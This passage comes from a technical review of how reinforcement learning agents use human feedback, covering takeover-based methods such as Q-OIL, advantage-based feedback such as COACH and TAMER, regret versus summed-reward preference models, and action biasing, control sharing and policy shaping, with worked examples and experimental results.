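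RLIF greatly outperformed these experts, but in two of the three tasks it did so mainly when the timing of the takeovers was informative. The value-based takeovers also followed the rule that the theory assumes, and real people may not follow it. With a human operator, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with a 100 per cent success rate in 20 minutes, and reached 95 per cent at unfolding a cloth.

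A penalty also leaves the goal undefined unless the person objects to a lack of progress. If no one interrupts it, a robot that stands still earns 0, the same as one that finishes the task.

### Why people take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks and used separately trained value functions to judge about 200,000 steps. Relative to the best action, the robot's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they did not. People tended to take over after the state's value had stopped rising or had fallen over several steps. Their corrections were worse than the reference policy's actions and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned.

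These findings count against both sets of assumptions, because the person's action is not always good enough for a high label, and the step just before a takeover is not always the cause. However, interventions during stalls reduce the risk that an RLIF agent learns to stand still. The evidence about single actions is weaker than it looks, because one step changes the value very little in a long task, and a few slightly bad steps in a row could look like a stall.

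Q-OIL, the method the researchers built on these findings, uses two value networks. The task network learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic network adds a bonus b when the person was in control, but takes the next state's value from the task network:

target = r + b + γQ_task(s',a')

The agent improves its policy with the optimistic network, so the bonus encourages it to try the person's actions. The bonus never enters another step's target, so it does not reward the actions that caused the takeover. In simulation, success was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, but it fell as the bonus grew when a single network was used for both purposes.

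The bonus should also fade. When values are stored in a table, an action that only the person has taken keeps its full bonus. If this leads the agent to choose the action, each repeat without help lowers the average bonus, until the agent's choice depends on the task reward. The agent can therefore abandon a poor correction. PVP has no task reward from which to learn that a correction was poor.

Q-OIL outperformed competing methods, including PVP and RLIF, when simulated people took over after stalls. In a further test, four real people trained agents on two simulated tasks with six methods. Q-OIL again did best, while RLIF failed to learn within the steps allowed. These comparisons are not quite equal, because Q-OIL learns from a task reward and PVP and RLIF were designed to work without one.

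Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controls two real robot arms. After training, the model put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for reinforcement learning combined with imitation. When pouring coffee beans, it succeeded seven times out of ten, compared with three, but there were too few attempts to be sure of a difference.

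### Going beyond the person's corrections

Other recent robot methods also limit how closely the agent follows the person. For example, the 2025 paper *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* treats the choice between copying the person and reinforcement learning as a separate problem for each state. It argues that copying works better in states where people correct reliably, while a well-trained value network can surpass them in other states. The robot gets a reward of 10 for success and loses 0.05 at every other step, so its values do not depend only on the person's opinion.

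*ReF-HIL* (2026) divides actions rather than states, using a region around the person's action. Outside the region, updates move the policy towards a reference action, and inside it they follow the learned values. This lets the robot refine a correction without repeating it exactly.

*UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned value model to decide when to intervene and which earlier state to recover towards. It labels the steps of a successful attempt from 0 to 1 in proportion to elapsed time, and every step of a failed attempt 0. This avoids asking a person to judge each action, but it can mislabel steps. If a robot drops an object, picks it up again and then succeeds, the step where it dropped the object still gets a higher label than the step before.

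## Feedback as a comparison with current or best behaviour

TAMER and PVP treat a person's judgement of an action as fixed, however well the agent is doing. But a trainer may judge each action against what the agent usually does, praising a mediocre step from a poor agent and punishing the same step once the agent has improved. Such feedback resembles an advantage, which is an action's value minus the state's value under some policy, either the agent's current one or the best one possible.

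### The same step from a good dog and a bad dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

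The dog ignored the ratings and followed a script. In the first two attempts it behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the long detour. Everyone therefore saw the same first step in the third attempt, and only the dog's history differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

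Ratings in the "bad" group differed from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01). No fixed label for the step can reproduce this change of sign. However, the ratings fit the advantage only loosely. In the "alright" group, the dog always took the detour, so taking it again had an advantage of 0, yet this group gave the lowest ratings. Participants in the "alright" and "good" groups may have been comparing the step with the best route rather than with the dog's usual behaviour.

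MacGlashan and colleagues argue that an advantage captures several useful training habits. One is to praise less as a behaviour becomes reliable. In the A-B-G example, going on from B to G has an advantage of 0.16 when the robot does so half the time, 0.02 when it does so nine times out of ten, and 0 when it always does. Others are to give more feedback for bigger improvements, and to praise a half-right action until the learner can do better and then punish it.

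### Putting the press in place of the error

Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the policy, such as the actor's preferences, and let π(s,a) be the probability of taking action a in state s. Policy-gradient methods change θ in the direction that raises the expected return ρ fastest:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

Here ∇ means the derivatives with respect to θ, and d(s) measures how often the policy visits s, with later visits discounted. An agent following the policy already samples states and actions at roughly these rates, so it can estimate the sum one step at a time:

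Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a)

This update is correct on average if the mean of f is Q(s,a), or Q(s,a) minus any v(s) that does not depend on the action. The v(s) term drops out because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0.

If v(s) is the state value V(s), then f estimates the advantage, as the error δ does in an ordinary actor-critic method. If a person's feedback also equals the advantage on average, it can replace δ, and the agent needs neither a task reward nor a critic. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses this idea, and with such feedback it converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. To give such feedback, the trainer has to estimate the agent's policy by watching the agent.

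The real-time version works as follows:

1. The agent draws an action from its current policy.
2. The program adds up the presses since the last step to get f.
3. It multiplies a running trace e by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds ∇π/π for the action taken d steps ago. The delay d allows for the trainer's reaction time.
4. It changes θ by αfe. If the trainer pressed nothing, the policy stays the same.

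The trace lets one press strengthen a whole run of earlier actions, but it also means that feedback is again summed over later steps. Each action gets credit for its own feedback, plus λ times the next step's feedback, λ² times the one after, and so on, so λ acts like a discount factor. If the feedback is exactly the advantage, the later terms average 0 under the current policy, but ordinary praise does not cancel. Suppose the robot chooses its direction at B by tossing a coin, and every step forward gets 0.5 and every step back gets 0. With λ = 0.9, stepping back earns an average credit of about 1.10 and stepping forward earns 0.5, so the updates favour stepping back. With λ = 0, the credits are 0 and 0.5, so the updates favour stepping forward.

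Shah and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the feedback reflects a reward, a target policy or an advantage. They proved that their episodic variant, E-COACH, converges for all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used a camera and chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller, giving +1, +4 or −1. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so a press mainly affected the previous 20 steps, or about two-thirds of a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so a press reached back more than five minutes.

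The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple responses to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was near. For the fourth, the researcher taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close, then did the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the researcher taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and pressed +4 to reinforce the whole approach. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

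TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that built on earlier lessons. The researchers expected it to fail with the lure, because it cannot reinforce a long run of actions. The study used one expert trainer and reported only qualitative results, so it does not show how well other people could train with COACH.

### What goes wrong when the labels are stored

TAMER also forgot things it had learned. To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach a robot to stay still when it saw the ball, with many rapid presses that added up to a large label. They then taught the robot to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, which gave a smaller label, and the robot moved forward.

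TAMER treats the press as a new measurement of how good staying is. If the stored value is 10 and the press is worth 1, the program lowers its estimate towards 1, below the value for moving forward. In COACH, any positive press makes the action more likely, so a trainer can praise less over time without undoing what the program has learned.

Storing the labels as rewards causes a different problem. In the earlier three-cell corridor, suppose the trainer gives exact advantages as the robot improves:

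- At first the robot always goes left, so stepping left from cell 2 has an advantage of 0.
- Later it tosses a coin at every step, and stepping right from cell 1 has an advantage of 0.43.
- In the end it always goes right, and the steps right from cells 2 and 3 have an advantage of 0.

Each of these labels was correct when the trainer gave it. But if the program keeps them and sums them as rewards, each round trip between cells 1 and 2 earns 0.43, while going to the dock from cell 2 earns nothing.

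A full set of labels from any one policy would have been safe. For example, under the coin-tossing robot's policy, stepping left from cell 2 has an advantage of −1.38, so the circuit gives a net loss. A policy's advantage is the average of r + γV(s') − V(s), which is the task reward plus potential-based shaping with V as the potential. Labels from different stages of training use different potentials, which no longer cancel.

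### Incentives or messages

COACH assumes that feedback is a comment on the learner's behaviour rather than a reward for it to collect. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested which way people use feedback when they teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reported these experiments again with several new ones. If teachers expect a learner to collect as much reward as it can, they should avoid feedback that lets it gain reward by repeating a loop of actions. Such loops do not matter if teachers expect the learner to work out from the feedback which actions are correct.

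The task was to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping on four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves by different dogs, from −1 for a mild shock to 1 for treats. One loop led up the path and back to the start through the garden, with four moves that a teacher would praise and two that a teacher would scold. Its ratings summed to 1.20 on average, and 36 people gave it a positive total. When asked, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all. Most of them therefore created loops that they should have expected a reward-seeking dog to enjoy.

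The kind of feedback made little difference. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created such loops when the scale had only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did when it had only praise and scolding.

However, a cluster analysis put only 15 of the original 39 participants in a group that praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 tended to praise any move onto a path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. The other eight fell into smaller groups.

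In the next experiment, 37 people taught a single dog that followed a script and improved over several days. Praise for correct steps declined, but on the last day 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total, with an average of 0.67. Another 41 people taught a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The loop's average total was 0.19, which was not reliably different from 0, but correct steps on the path still received about 0.43. If people gave pure advantages, this praise would have disappeared once the dog stopped making mistakes. People seem to combine a lasting judgment of whether an action is correct with a reaction to the learner's progress.

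The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Four of the six programs treated feedback as reward and summed it, and the other two inferred which policy the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but were much more successful at teaching the full route to the two that inferred a policy. The other four often kept receiving praise on the path without entering the house.

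In simulations, a teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished mistakes could train all six programs. The problem was therefore the kind of feedback people gave. People did not reduce their praise for correct steps when a program exploited it. But in the earlier maze experiments, many of Knox and Stone's trainers gave more blame than praise when the agent looked far ahead. People may find it easier to add punishment than to withhold praise for a correct action.

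*Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that people also treat punishment as a message. They expected harmless punishments that communicated something to work as well as harmful ones.

### What people compare when they choose between two clips

Many systems ask people to choose the better of two short clips of behaviour instead of rating single steps. To learn from these choices, the program needs a model of how people make them. The usual form is

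P(person prefers clip 1) = 1/(1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the clips' scores. The program fits a function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Two models of the score have received the most attention:

- In the summed-reward model, S is the total reward within the clip, which researchers call its partial return.
- In the regret model, S is the sum of A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) over the clip, where the star means values under the best policy. A* is 0 for a best action and negative for any other, and regret is the same sum with its sign reversed.

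*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model. In one of its examples, an agent should reach a goal quickly and receives a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because each wrong step wastes two moves. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip with a probability of about 98 per cent.

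The two models can also predict opposite choices. Suppose one clip ends just before a car hits a wall at high speed, and another shows a car escaping with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised within the clips, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a grid-world driving task. The regret model predicted these choices better than the summed-reward model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. They also proved that unlimited choices made according to regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Choices made according to summed reward don't always do this, for example when each clip is a single step. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is less likely in tasks they know little about.

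### Advantage mistaken for reward

Most systems assume the summed-reward model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a system learns if people actually choose by regret. Both models score a clip by summing some function g(s,a), and the program fits g the same way under either model. If people choose by regret, g approximates A*, but the program treats it as a reward and sums it over future steps.

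An agent uses g correctly by acting greedily, taking the action with the highest g in each state. It needs no discount factor or further reinforcement learning, because g already measures how far each action falls short of the best one.

If g equals A* exactly, both uses lead to the same best policies, whatever γ is. The highest g in every state is then 0, so the best possible sum from any state is also 0. When g is summed, the value of an action is therefore g(s,a) + γ × 0 = g(s,a). In the A-B-G example, A* is 0 for both forward steps and −0.19 for stepping back from B. Looping for ever from B sums to −1, compared with 0 for finishing.

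This A* is also the task reward shaped with V* as the potential, so using it as the reward can speed up learning. In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with A* as the reward than with the true reward. The same was true with a function g learned from 100,000 simulated preferences, though acting greedily on g would have required no Q-learning.

A learned g usually does not have a maximum of exactly 0 in every state. One reason is that adding the same constant to g everywhere does not change choices between clips of equal length. Suppose the constant is 0.2 in the A-B-G example. Finishing from B is now worth 0.2, and stepping back has a g of 0.01. Looping is worth (0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2)/0.19 = 1, so an agent that sums g never finishes. An agent that uses g greedily compares 0.2 with 0.01 and goes on to G. A negative constant makes any ending attractive to an agent that sums g, even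 in a task that the agent should continue forever.

Knox and colleagues predicted that, in tasks without discounting, the result would depend on whether the highest total g of any loop is positive or negative. An agent that sums g never ends the attempt if that total is positive, and always ends it if the total is negative. Summing should therefore do worse than greedy use when this bias is wrong for the task, and can do better when it is right. They tested this with simulated preferences based on regret in 90 very small grid worlds. Performance differed between the two uses in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of these matched the prediction. In the other two, both agents performed close to the best possible level.

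When the researchers shifted g to make its maximum 0 in every state, they found no difference between the two uses. They do not recommend this in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had chosen by summed reward. Instead, they suggest letting clips continue after an attempt ends, with the agent staying in the final state for a reward of 0. A clip in which the attempt ends early then includes several of these idle steps, so adding a constant to all the other steps would change the predicted choices.

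In 30 larger grid worlds, this moved the maximum of g closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. Summing g did poorly without the idle steps, while greedy use was hardly affected. The paper's main text says this, but two of its figure captions attribute the improvement to greedy use instead. The captions fit the theory less well, because adding a constant to g does not change greedy choices. The high rate of agreement in the very small grid worlds therefore does not show that summing is safe in general.

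The same argument may explain how some language models are trained. Developers often fit a score to people's choices between single responses, then train the model to produce high-scoring responses without adding up scores over later turns of the conversation. Treating the score as a reward would require an unexplained discount factor of 0, but if it is an advantage, the model only needs to choose the highest-scoring response at each turn.

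### Training people to fit the model

A designer can also try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make people follow a chosen model without changing what they want from the task. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A designer might aim for the summed-reward model even if regret describes people better, because learning a reward function from regret requires the program to re-estimate the best policy's values whenever that function changes. Contrastive preference learning avoids this by using the regret model to learn a policy directly.

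The study also considers a third model, the change in expected return. It scores a clip by adding the reward within it to the change in the best policy's value from start to end. In a task without randomness, this score equals negative regret, so the 2022 human data cannot be used to distinguish the two models. They differ when outcomes depend on chance, so a clip of someone making a bad bet and winning has a high change in expected return but also high regret. A related model from 2024, bootstrapped return, does not assume that people judge the start and end states by the best policy's values.

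Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of influencing people:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Show people each clip's regret or summed reward | Choices closely followed either target model |
| Train people to apply a model | Choices closely followed either target model |
| Change only the question | Choices moved towards the target, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings |

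The first method is only a proof of concept, because the designer has to know the reward function the system is meant to learn. Training people does not require knowing the reward function for the final task, but the skill did not transfer reliably. In a new task, people's choices did not conform at all to one of the models. The researchers suggest that learning a model and then applying it to another task may have been too tiring.

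People may also change their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they believed the judgements would train a learning system. Sometimes they overrode their own view to teach the system a norm. Like the teachers who kept praising correct steps, they chose feedback for its effect on the learner.

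## Feedback used only to choose actions, and the direct comparisons

Designers often cannot tell whether a button press reflects an action's long-run value, its advantage or something else. They can limit the damage from a wrong guess by letting feedback affect only which action the agent picks. The agent still learns its values from the task reward, so this approach needs one, unlike TAMER and COACH.

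### Action biasing and control sharing

Knox and Stone named the two rules described earlier that use feedback only to choose actions. Action biasing picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βH(s,a). With probability β, control sharing picks the action with the highest H(s,a), and otherwise the agent chooses as usual.

The rules behave differently when Q and H disagree. In the earlier A-B-G case, the robot has learned the true task values, but H wrongly gives stepping back from B a higher value than going on. With β = 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.38, action biasing always makes the robot go on, while control sharing makes it step back 30 per cent of the time. At the start of training, when all the task values are 0, action biasing follows H every time, but control sharing is still guaranteed to follow it only 30 per cent of the time.

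Control sharing uses only the order of H's predictions, so a given β means the same in every task. In action biasing, the right β depends on the units of both Q and H.

### What the values converge to

H does not appear in the Q-learning update and only influences which state-action pair the agent updates next. Q-learning converges to the optimal policy's action values regardless of how actions are chosen, provided that the values are stored in a table, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Bad feedback makes the agent visit useful pairs less often, which delays their updates but does not change the values they converge to. The agent can still behave wrongly until β has faded, because it chooses actions using H as well as Q.

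With Sarsa, β must fade for the learned values to be correct as well, because the target uses the action the agent takes next. With the same wrong H, suppose the robot uses control sharing with β fixed at 0.5 and otherwise picks the action with the higher Q. Sarsa's value for stepping back is then about 0.68 instead of 0.81, because a robot that returns to B is quite likely to step back again. The value rises to 0.81 as β fades to 0.

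If β is so large that the agent never tries some action, that action keeps its starting value under either method, so the agent also needs to act randomly at times. The guarantee is weaker when a linear model or neural network replaces the table, because updates in the states that H steers the agent towards also change the values of other states.

### Policy shaping

Both rules require the designer to choose β and how fast it fades. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) replaces these choices with an estimate of how often the person's feedback is correct. Its method, Advise, assumes that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct with probability C, independently of the others.

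Suppose an action has m "right" labels and n "wrong" ones. The probability of getting these labels is proportional to C^m (1 − C)^n if the action is good, and to (1 − C)^m C^n if it is bad. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

where Δ = m − n. Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one best action, so labels for one action are evidence about the others. The probability that action a is best is then proportional to

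C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The agent also uses its own experience to estimate the probability that each action is best. It does this with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws many samples from these distributions and counts how often each action has the highest value. For each action, it then multiplies the resulting probability by the one from human feedback, and rescales the products to sum to 1.

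For example, suppose C is 0.8 and a person has labelled going on from B "right" three times and "wrong" once, so Δ is 2. Stepping back has no labels. The feedback gives odds of 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1, for going on. If the robot's own experience gives odds of 4 to 1 for stepping back, the combined odds are 16 to 4 for going on, and the robot goes on 80 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the person had mistakenly given the same labels to stepping back. Once experience makes the robot 99 per cent sure that going on is better, the odds with the feedback included are 99 to 16 in favour of going on, so the robot goes on 86 per cent of the time, even though no one has reduced the weight of the feedback. More experience would raise that percentage further.

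Repeated mistakes are harder to overcome. At C = 0.8, each wrong label multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong conclusion by 4, so ten of them multiply those odds by about a million. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again, which would break the assumption that errors are independent.

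They tested the method with 26 people, who judged recorded moves in a small version of the game Pac-Man. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games using these labels, with C set to 0.7. On one board, its average score was 426 without feedback, 444 with labels from a program that knew a winning strategy, and 462 with labels from people. On another, the corresponding scores were 354, 372 and 413. The program had marked moves as bad only because they belonged to a different winning strategy. This suggests that assuming a single best action can make labels less useful.

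### Policy-invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) as a replacement for dynamic advice. It learns two sets of values by Sarsa. One is Q, from the task reward. The other, here called P, is the expected discounted sum of future advice. (The original stores P with its sign reversed.) The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + βP(s,a)

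The weight β starts at 1 and falls by 1/N after each attempt, until it reaches 0. A larger N keeps the advice in use for longer.

Unlike action biasing, PIES sums the advice over future steps. Behboudian and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent can consider the long-term consequences of following the advice. But it also brings back the loop, because for a given policy, Q + βP is exactly the value the agent would learn if βH were part of its reward. In the A-B-G example, praise of more than about 0.27 per forward step makes looping worthwhile, so praise of 0.5 does so until β falls below about 0.54. With N = 50, this takes 24 attempts. β falls only when an attempt ends, so the robot also needs a step limit or an occasional random action to end those attempts.

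Keeping P separate leaves only task reward in Q, so the agent has no old praise to unlearn when β reaches 0.

In the 2-by-2 grid where dynamic advice had failed, PIES found the best policy over 50 runs, whether the advice was good or bad. Good advice sped up learning only slightly, because an agent without advice already needed few attempts. The speedup from good advice was clearer on a 20-by-20 grid and in cart pole, where PIES learned faster than both Sarsa and the corrected version of dynamic advice.

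However, the researchers chose N by comparing results. In the small grid, the best of the four values they tried was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make this choice in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also objects that a fixed schedule can waste time on bad advice and drop good advice too early. It proposes using bandit algorithms instead, which learn to choose among several options based on their results.

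### Eight combinations in mountain car

An experiment to find the best entry point has to keep the feedback model fixed and change only how the agent uses it. Knox and Stone did this in 2010 with models from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents in mountain car. One was the best trainer, and the other was near the middle of the group. Each learning agent used Sarsa(λ) with a linear model of Q and received −1 for every step before the goal. They ran each combination of feedback model and method at least 30 times, with 500 attempts per run.

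| Use of H | Result |
|---|---|
| Add βH to the reward | Worked |
| Give H to the value function as an extra input | Worse than Sarsa(λ) alone |
| Train Q to match H before learning | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Add βH to Q everywhere (Q augmentation) | Worked |
| Add "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | Helped with the better model, harmed with the other |
| Add βH to Q only when choosing (action biasing) | Best total reward |
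| Follow H with probability β (control sharing) | Second-best total reward |
| Use the highest H in each state as a potential | Little effect |

With the typical trainer's model, the four methods that worked beat both Sarsa(λ) and TAMER in total reward and in final performance. With the better model, only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than TAMER. Almost all the combinations that ended above Sarsa(λ) after 500 attempts also ended above a Sarsa(λ) agent that had 1,000, so the gains were not just a head start.

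The weak effect of the potential suggests that H contained little information about which states were better than others. Knox and Stone infer that the trainers' feedback mainly compared the actions within a state. They add that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states.

These results depended on the starting values. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when its values started at 0, but nearly all the combinations did better when their values started at about −120. High starting values push an agent towards actions it has not tried, which here are the bad actions that feedback had steered it away from. Starting near −120 avoids this, because a good action's value rises when the agent tries it.

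The comparison did not completely isolate the effect of where feedback enters the algorithm. In three of the four successful methods, the weight β shrank by 2 per cent after each attempt, while none of the four weakest methods used a shrinking weight. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred because the feedback's influence lasted too long.

### Four combinations on two tasks

Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods further in 2012. They repeated the mountain car experiment with the same trainers' records, using at least 40 runs per method. They also added cart pole, with runs of 150 attempts. A method had to pass four tests: beat Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone, both in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. The table gives the results at each method's best β.

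| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Passed all four | Passed all four |
| Control sharing | Passed all four | Passed all four |
| Q augmentation | Passed three | Passed all four, but significantly worse than the two above |
| Reward shaping | Passed three | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) |

In mountain car, neither Q augmentation nor reward shaping beat TAMER in total reward. Knox and Stone concluded from these results that a method generally does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it alters the update of Q. Q augmentation does both, and its performance fell in between. They think designers often add feedback to the reward to guide exploration, but this works only indirectly, by changing what the agent is trying to learn. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly.

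The ranking is consistent, but the rule is not the only possible explanation. Q augmentation is nearly equivalent to choosing different starting values, so its guidance can wear off as the agent learns, even if β stays fixed. Action biasing keeps influencing the agent's choices until β has faded. Its advantage may therefore come from longer-lasting guidance rather than a cleaner update.

The evidence is also limited because all the runs used only three models, and repeating a run reduces only the uncertainty about how an agent learns from a given model. Two models came from mountain-car trainers, and one of the researchers trained the third, for cart pole. All three came from people training TAMER agents. They might have given different feedback to an agent that summed it, which could have improved the results for reward shaping. Both tasks are small, and both value functions were linear.

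Knox and Stone do cite some support from a third task. Sridharan found in 2011 that action biasing improved learning in keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two others.

### How large β should be

Results at each method's best β don't show how much work it takes to find that value. Knox and Stone therefore also examined how badly each method did at its worst β, how wide a range of values helped, and whether any value worked in both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

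For action biasing, the upper end of the useful range was around 100 in mountain car and 200 in cart pole. These numbers are large because H was usually between −2 and 2, while a good mountain-car policy takes about 100 steps and so has values near −100. For control sharing, the upper end was around 2 in mountain car and 1 in cart pole. Starting above 1 only delays when the agent begins choosing actions itself.

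Sridharan tried to set β automatically, making it larger when Q and H agreed on the best action. This protects the agent from a poor model once its own values are good. But early in training, Q can disagree with H simply because the agent has learned nothing yet.

The best weight also depends on how reliable the feedback is. Griffith and colleagues varied the size of the feedback signal in action biasing for Pac-Man. A value of 1,000 per label improved learning when half the steps were labelled and 80 per cent of the labels were correct. When every step was labelled but only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, the same value made the agent perform far worse than one without feedback, and the best value was 0.

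The best weight also varies across studies that add brain signals to the reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) found the highest success rate at a weight of 0.3 and a plateau or decline at 0.4 and above. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) found that 0.7 was the best of three weights.

### Letting the trainer step in during learning

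In the comparisons so far, people finished training H before the agent began to learn from task reward. If a trainer can step in at any time, a β that only fades is unsuitable because it may be near 0 when the trainer returns, or still high in parts of the task where no one has given feedback. Knox and Stone addressed this with an eligibility module, which sets β for each situation according to how recently someone trained the agent in similar ones.

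The module describes the current state and action by a list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1. For each feature, it keeps a trace e that records recent training:

1. On each step during training, every trace rises by 0.2 times its feature's current value, up to a maximum of 1.
2. On each step without training, every trace shrinks by a constant factor.
3. The weight is a constant c times the average trace, with the active features counting most:

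   β = c(e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …)/(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Suppose two features have values of 1 and 0.5 and traces of 0.8 and 0.2. The average trace, weighted by feature value, is (0.8 + 0.1)/1.5 = 0.6, so with c = 100, β is 60. In a part of the task where no one has trained the agent, the traces are 0 and the agent follows its own values. A trainer who arrives late can therefore see what the agent has already learned before changing it.

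One of the researchers trained all the agents, either from the first attempt or after the agent had learned alone for 20 attempts in mountain car or 25 in cart pole. Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed Sarsa(λ) on both tasks. The smallest gain came from control sharing with late training in cart pole, where the agent still collected almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ). But each condition had only three runs, too few to show statistical significance.

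Training from the start gave the most reward over the whole run. To test whether the agent's earlier learning helped, Knox and Stone also compared periods of equal length, each starting when training began. The agents that had first learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other, although they received fewer training attempts.

### Rare and wrong feedback

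Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in two small games. Pac-Man had a 5-by-5 grid and one ghost. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. A program gave the feedback, so the researchers could control how often it came and how often it was correct. All four methods used Bayesian Q-learning.

The table shows the gain in total reward over 300 attempts, compared with the same learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible. A negative number means feedback made learning worse.

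| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% of steps, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Every step, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
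| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 50% of steps, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The published table appears to swap the frequency and accuracy figures for the two middle conditions. The version here follows the paper's text and learning curves.)

Action biasing did better than reward shaping in all eight cases, though often by a small margin. Control sharing did worse than reward shaping in all eight, the opposite of what Knox and Stone had found, probably because of the rule for its weight. Each label raised the weight for that state and action by 1, enough to give the feedback full control over the choice of action, and the weight fell by only 0.001 on each step without a label. When labels were often wrong, the agent kept following them. Using feedback only to choose actions therefore does not guarantee fast learning,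 because a badly set weight can keep the agent on the wrong actions for a long time.

Advise did best in six of the eight cases, but the test favoured it in several ways. It received the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. The researchers also subtracted 10 from the reward for any equally good alternative action, so that each state had only one best action, as Advise assumes. Reward shaping had to use a signal of 1 in Frogger, because larger signals led to endless loops when feedback was rare or wrong.

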